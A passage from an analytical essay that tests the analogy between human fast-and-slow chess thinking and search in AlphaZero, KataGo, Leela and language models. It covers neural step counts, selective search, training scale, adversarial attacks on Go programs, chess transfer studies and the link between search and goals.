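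*Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking* avoids the assumption by using a more modest definition, which counts a machine as having System 2 if it can perform better by using more computation when answering. GPT-OSS-120B meets that standard in four-in-a-row, regardless of what its deeper lines contribute. AlphaZero's tree search also meets it, since it plays better with more simulations, although it produces no written reasoning.

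## Where does the analogy fail?

Chess players, AlphaZero and GPT-OSS-120B all play better when they can compute for longer. They differ, though, in how much they can do in a given time and in how they acquired their skill. Each difference undermines some of the conclusions people draw from the analogy, but not others.

### How many steps fit into a glance?

In the grandmaster argument, one second of human thought counts as roughly one forward pass. We can check this by comparing how many sequential steps each takes. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) point out that people can name a picture in about half a second and that a neuron needs a few milliseconds per step, so the brain must name the picture in about a hundred steps. The best computer programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks. They call this limit the "hundred-step-rule",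 which comes from Jerome Feldman's earlier work with Dana Ballard.

At five milliseconds per step, a grandmaster gets through about 200 steps in one second. The number of steps a network takes depends on how many layers it has. Each transformer layer has two stages, one that moves information between squares or words and one that processes it in place, so it seems fair to count two steps per layer.

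| Network | Layers | Steps in one forward pass | Time neurons would need for as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | 15 | 30 | 0.15 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 122 | 0.61 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 192 | 0.96 seconds |

By this count, GPT-3 has about as many steps as the grandmaster and Leela has far fewer. But a neuron's step is very different from a layer's. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) estimates that a neuron has about 10,000 connections and sends about five bits per second, while one layer of Leela can exchange long lists of numbers between all 64 squares. But the brain can send signals around the same circuit repeatedly, whereas a forward pass uses each layer only once. So we can't use the count to judge whether the brain or the network has more room for search.

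How long a person takes to work something out is also a bad guide to whether a network can do it in one pass. Gobet's SEARCH model assumes that a player takes two seconds to carry out a move mentally, which is about 400 neural steps. If Leela needed that many steps, it couldn't look ahead even one ply. Yet the move it would make two plies later affects its current choice, and Cruz found faint traces of the seventh ply.

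A defender of the analogy can still make the weaker claim that brains and networks both have to do most of their work in parallel, and that neither is big enough to try everything in parallel. The hundred-step rule excludes long programs that run one instruction at a time in the brain, and a network with 15 layers can't run them either. Feldman notes that each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain. A separate neuron for every possible line between two points on the retina would require 10<sup>12</sup> neurons, ten times as many as the brain has. In chess, there are about 64 billion sequences of seven plies (35<sup>7</sup>), more than 200 times the number of parameters in Ruoss and colleagues' transformer. Leela must therefore leave out nearly all of them, as people do.

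A parallel system can also settle on one option without going through a list. Feldman and colleagues give the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in two ways, each with a different corner closest to them. Their model has 26 units, which stand for the corners, the edges and the two readings. Each unit strengthens those compatible with it and suppresses those that conflict with it, until the active units all fit one reading. A chess network might settle between two plans in a similar way. Whether that counts as search depends on whether the competing signals reflect what each plan leads to. A researcher looking for moves examined one by one could miss this process.

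The comparison of a glance with a forward pass is also of little help in understanding a language model that writes a reasoning trace, because writing the trace takes many passes.

### Do people search narrowly because it is efficient?

The masters in Gobet's Swiss sample considered about three first moves, perhaps because they had no choice. Working memory is small and each imagined move takes seconds, so even a strong player has to leave most moves out. If the masters were selective only because of these limits, their selectivity is no reason to expect a well-trained network to examine few options too.

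People seem to economize on planning. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 65 people played a phone game in which they had to collect all the gems on a grid without passing through the same point twice. Some problems could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning a route through as many as eight. The study compared each person's path, up to the first time they turned back, with eight versions of a planning program that differed only in planning depth. For each group of problems, the version that matched people best was the one with the minimum depth needed to solve those problems.

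Eluchans and colleagues interpret this as a sensible way to save memory and time. Their participants also earned more points for finishing sooner, which gave them a reason to stop planning early. A person who keeps planning until a route seems to work would produce the same result without first judging how much planning the problem needs. Either way, the depth people choose reflects the demands that planning places on them, and those demands are different for a network.

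A small calculation shows how much of the case for selectivity survives. If a player examines *b* moves at every ply and can afford *N* positions in the last ply, the depth is

*d* = ln *N* / ln *b*

A person who spends two seconds on each position can examine 300 positions in ten minutes, while AlphaZero, at 80,000 a second, can examine 4.8 million in one minute.

| | All 35 moves at every ply | Ten moves | Three moves |
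|---|---|---|---|
| Person (300 positions) | 1.6 plies | 2.5 plies | 5.2 plies |
| AlphaZero (4.8 million positions) | 4.3 plies | 6.7 plies | 14.0 plies |

Considering three moves instead of 35 makes the search 3.2 times as deep in both cases, because ln 35 / ln 3 doesn't depend on *N*. Selectivity therefore helps any system that searches a tree, so human limits can't fully explain it, though they may explain why people are *so* selective. Even when it considers ten moves at every ply, AlphaZero looks further ahead than a person who considers three, and it is less likely to leave out the best move. The player in Gobet's study searched so narrowly that he never thought of capturing the knight with his bishop.

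Within a forward pass, a network can process several candidate moves in parallel in the same layers, but each further move it looks ahead probably requires more layers. If it searches at all, it may therefore examine more moves than a master and follow each less far. The reasoning models in the four-in-a-row tournament also considered many moves and followed each only a short way, but they wrote out their candidates one after another, so parallel processing can't explain why they searched this way.

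Some human habits that researchers might look for in a network may be ways of coping with limited memory. De Groot's chess players may have kept returning to the same move, a habit called progressive deepening, because they couldn't keep the whole tree in mind. AlphaZero's search program stores the result of every simulation, so it returns to moves for a different reason. Failing to find progressive deepening in a network would therefore be weak evidence that it doesn't search.

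### How much more has the network practised?

AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess against itself, about 400 times as many as a person would play in thirty years at ten games a day. It also ran 800 simulations for each move. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues learned from 15.3 billion examples, which would take a person 485 years to view at one per second without a break.

This gap makes the balance between recognition and search in people weaker evidence about the balance in networks. A system with so much more practice can learn responses to many more situations, and may need less search to reach the same strength. Vendrov and others who expect networks to rely on heuristics could therefore argue that the human comparison understates this reliance, because a chess master's intuition is limited to what a person can learn from 110,000 games.

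A person can become a master after far fewer games than AlphaZero plays in training, which suggests that people and networks learn differently. The person must get much more out of each game. Players go over their losses, read books and listen to teachers, and a single explanation can change how they play from then on. Training a network changes its weights slightly after each batch of examples. Deliberation may therefore matter more to how people acquire their intuition than to how they use it, and AlphaZero's training includes a counterpart to only one part of that deliberation, the search for better moves.

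Comparing the number of games played is slightly unfair, though, because AlphaZero's network started from random weights, while a child who learns chess already has a brain shaped by evolution and can draw on centuries of other people's analysis. The analogy is also mainly about how a trained system chooses its moves, and two systems could choose in the same way after very different amounts of practice.

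AlphaZero's 44 million training games meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of enough practice, but only for the kinds of positions that come up when it plays itself. An opponent who plays differently can lead such a program into positions that rarely came up in its training.

### What happens when the position is strange?

The clearest evidence comes from KataGo, a Go program that trains and searches much like AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their program won 97% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, and it could still win when KataGo ran ten million.

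It did so even though, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes, amateurs easily beat it. It won by leading KataGo into positions with a large ring of connected stones, whose safety KataGo badly misjudged. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer and beat several other superhuman programs.

People handle these positions easily, and a novice can learn the defense from a short explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of making Go programs that play far better than people more robust, and trained new opponents against each. The table shows the results when the defended program ran 65,536 simulations per move, about a thousand times as many as KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level.

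| Defence | Games that a newly trained opponent won |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the known attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other | 42% |
| A 16-layer transformer instead of the usual type of network | 78% |

The defended programs learned to handle the particular attacks they had trained on. But the new opponents mostly won with other versions of the same ring, and they often needed only a small fraction of the computation used to train the defender. People could hardly tell some of the versions apart and found them all about equally easy to deal with. The networks evidently hadn't learned the general idea that a person picks up from one explanation. The third defence also makes the usual type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play training, in which a program only meets an opponent that is equally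 strong and judges positions the same way.

These results suggest that slow thinking can't be relied on to catch the errors of fast thinking. Klein's officer in the burning house noticed that something was wrong and changed what he was doing. KataGo can run thousands of simulations and still lose, probably because its search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network evaluates the ring wrongly now, it will usually do so five moves later too. The search has no other way to check the evaluation, whereas a person who doubts their first impression can, for instance, count how many moves it would take to capture the stones.

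More search did help against some attacks. One opponent won 81% of its games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when the defender ran 4,096. Supporters of the analogy can also point out that human experts have blind spots, as the candidate masters in the *Einstellung* experiments did. No human has faced an opponent that practised for millions of moves against an exact, unchanging copy of them. Such an opponent might find strange weaknesses in people too.

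These are good replies, but they don't remove the difference. The candidate masters missed a better way to win a position they were already winning, while KataGo loses games that an amateur would win. People also learn from the first such defeat, whereas KataGo's weights stay the same until somebody trains it again. The analogy supports trusting a network's quick answers in situations like those it trained on, but it gives no reason to assume that the network, or a search that relies on it, will detect unfamiliar situations.

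### Did chess teach the master to think ahead?

A child who learns chess can already think ahead about other things, such as how to get to school or what a parent will say. Masters might search well because chess taught them to, or because they applied an ability they already had, so their example may not help predict what a network will learn from chess alone.

If chess training created a general ability to deliberate, it should help with other tasks. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on cognitive tests, but *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out that people with more ability may be more likely to take up the game and do well at it. Experiments that teach chess to children are better evidence. *Your move* cites a review of 24 studies, with 2,788 pupils who received chess lessons and 2,433 who didn't. The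 lessons had an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations on cognitive and academic skills, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 63% of those who had no lessons.

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found that the effect shrinks in better-designed experiments, such as those where the comparison group also gets a new activity. They conclude that far transfer, in which a skill carries over to a loosely related field, rarely occurs. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* likewise describes the effects of chess instruction as minimal.

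Effects might be larger on tasks that resemble chess more closely than school mathematics does. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) compared 25 strong players, with an average rating of 2,405, and 25 psychology students of similar age. One task was the Tower of London, in which people work out how to move three balls between pegs to reach a given arrangement. Another used three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer, including the bat-and-ball problem.

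| Task | Chess players | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of London problems solved | 98% | 72% |
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer solved | 69% | 25% |
| Chose a larger payment later over a smaller one now | 49% | 24% |

These are large differences, but they may not come from playing chess. Campitelli and colleagues say their study can't show whether chess improves planning or attracts people who already plan well. They also didn't measure how long people thought. In an earlier study, chess players spent much more time than others on the Tower of London before moving. When the same researchers later limited that time, the difference between the groups was no longer reliable. So the players may have been more patient or more motivated rather than better at planning.

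Chess masters are poor evidence that training on chess produces search. They could think ahead to some extent before their first game, and the people who were best at it may have been more likely to keep playing. Experiments on Leela's network are better evidence of what chess training can create, because the network started from random weights and trained only on chess. Any look-ahead inside it must have come from that training.

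A pretrained language model is closer to the master in this respect. Before it plays a game like four-in-a-row, it has trained on an enormous range of text, much of it by people explaining their reasoning, and it can learn the rules from a sentence. Like a person, it brings general methods to the game, though the models in Chen and colleagues' tournament gained little from the deeper lines they wrote. Findings about internal search in chess networks may therefore not hold for language models, or vice versa.

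The lack of transfer does support one part of the analogy. If years of chess mostly add knowledge that is useful only in chess, then what a master learns from practice is fairly similar to what a chess network learns from training. The main difference is that the master can also ask whether the learned patterns apply.

### Does a system without search have no goals?

The analogy has mainly been used to explain how a system chooses its actions, which is a separate question from what the system aims at. A grandmaster playing blitz, for example, still wants to win while relying mostly on recognition.

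Some of the debate about mesa-optimizers makes it easy to confuse using search with having aims. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a model without internal search isn't a mesa-optimizer, but it could still have aims or cause harm. A blitz player with a bad aim would still have that aim when playing by intuition. Nor does using search imply having aims. A route planner searches thousands of roads, but it has no destination until somebody enters one.

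One could reply that the blitz player's aim comes from outside the heuristics. People have desires that last for years, and the player could stop at any time to consider whether to keep playing. A network that contained only learned responses might have nothing like this. Saying that it "wants" to win would then only describe the kind of moves that training had rewarded.

The overtrained rats kept pressing the lever, and still looked purposeful, after pressing no longer got them anything they wanted. A network made up of heuristics could behave similarly. It would then be dangerous in a different way from a system that pursues a goal, because it would persist in doing the wrong thing but wouldn't find new ways around an obstacle.

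Changing the goal is one way to tell a human player from a chess network. Suppose we tell the blitz player that whoever loses all their pieces first now wins. The player would immediately start trying to give pieces away, even though their learned patterns would be nearly useless. AlphaZero's network has no input for the new rule, so it would keep playing for checkmate until somebody retrained it. A language model can read the rule and may well try to follow it. In this respect it is more like the person, even if it does no more look-ahead than the chess network.

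Changing the obstacle instead of the goal tests whether an agent is flexible about means. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, an agent that reaches a red object by a route it has never taken shows some of this flexibility. That is a reason to take its aim seriously, whether it found the route by search or by very good heuristics.
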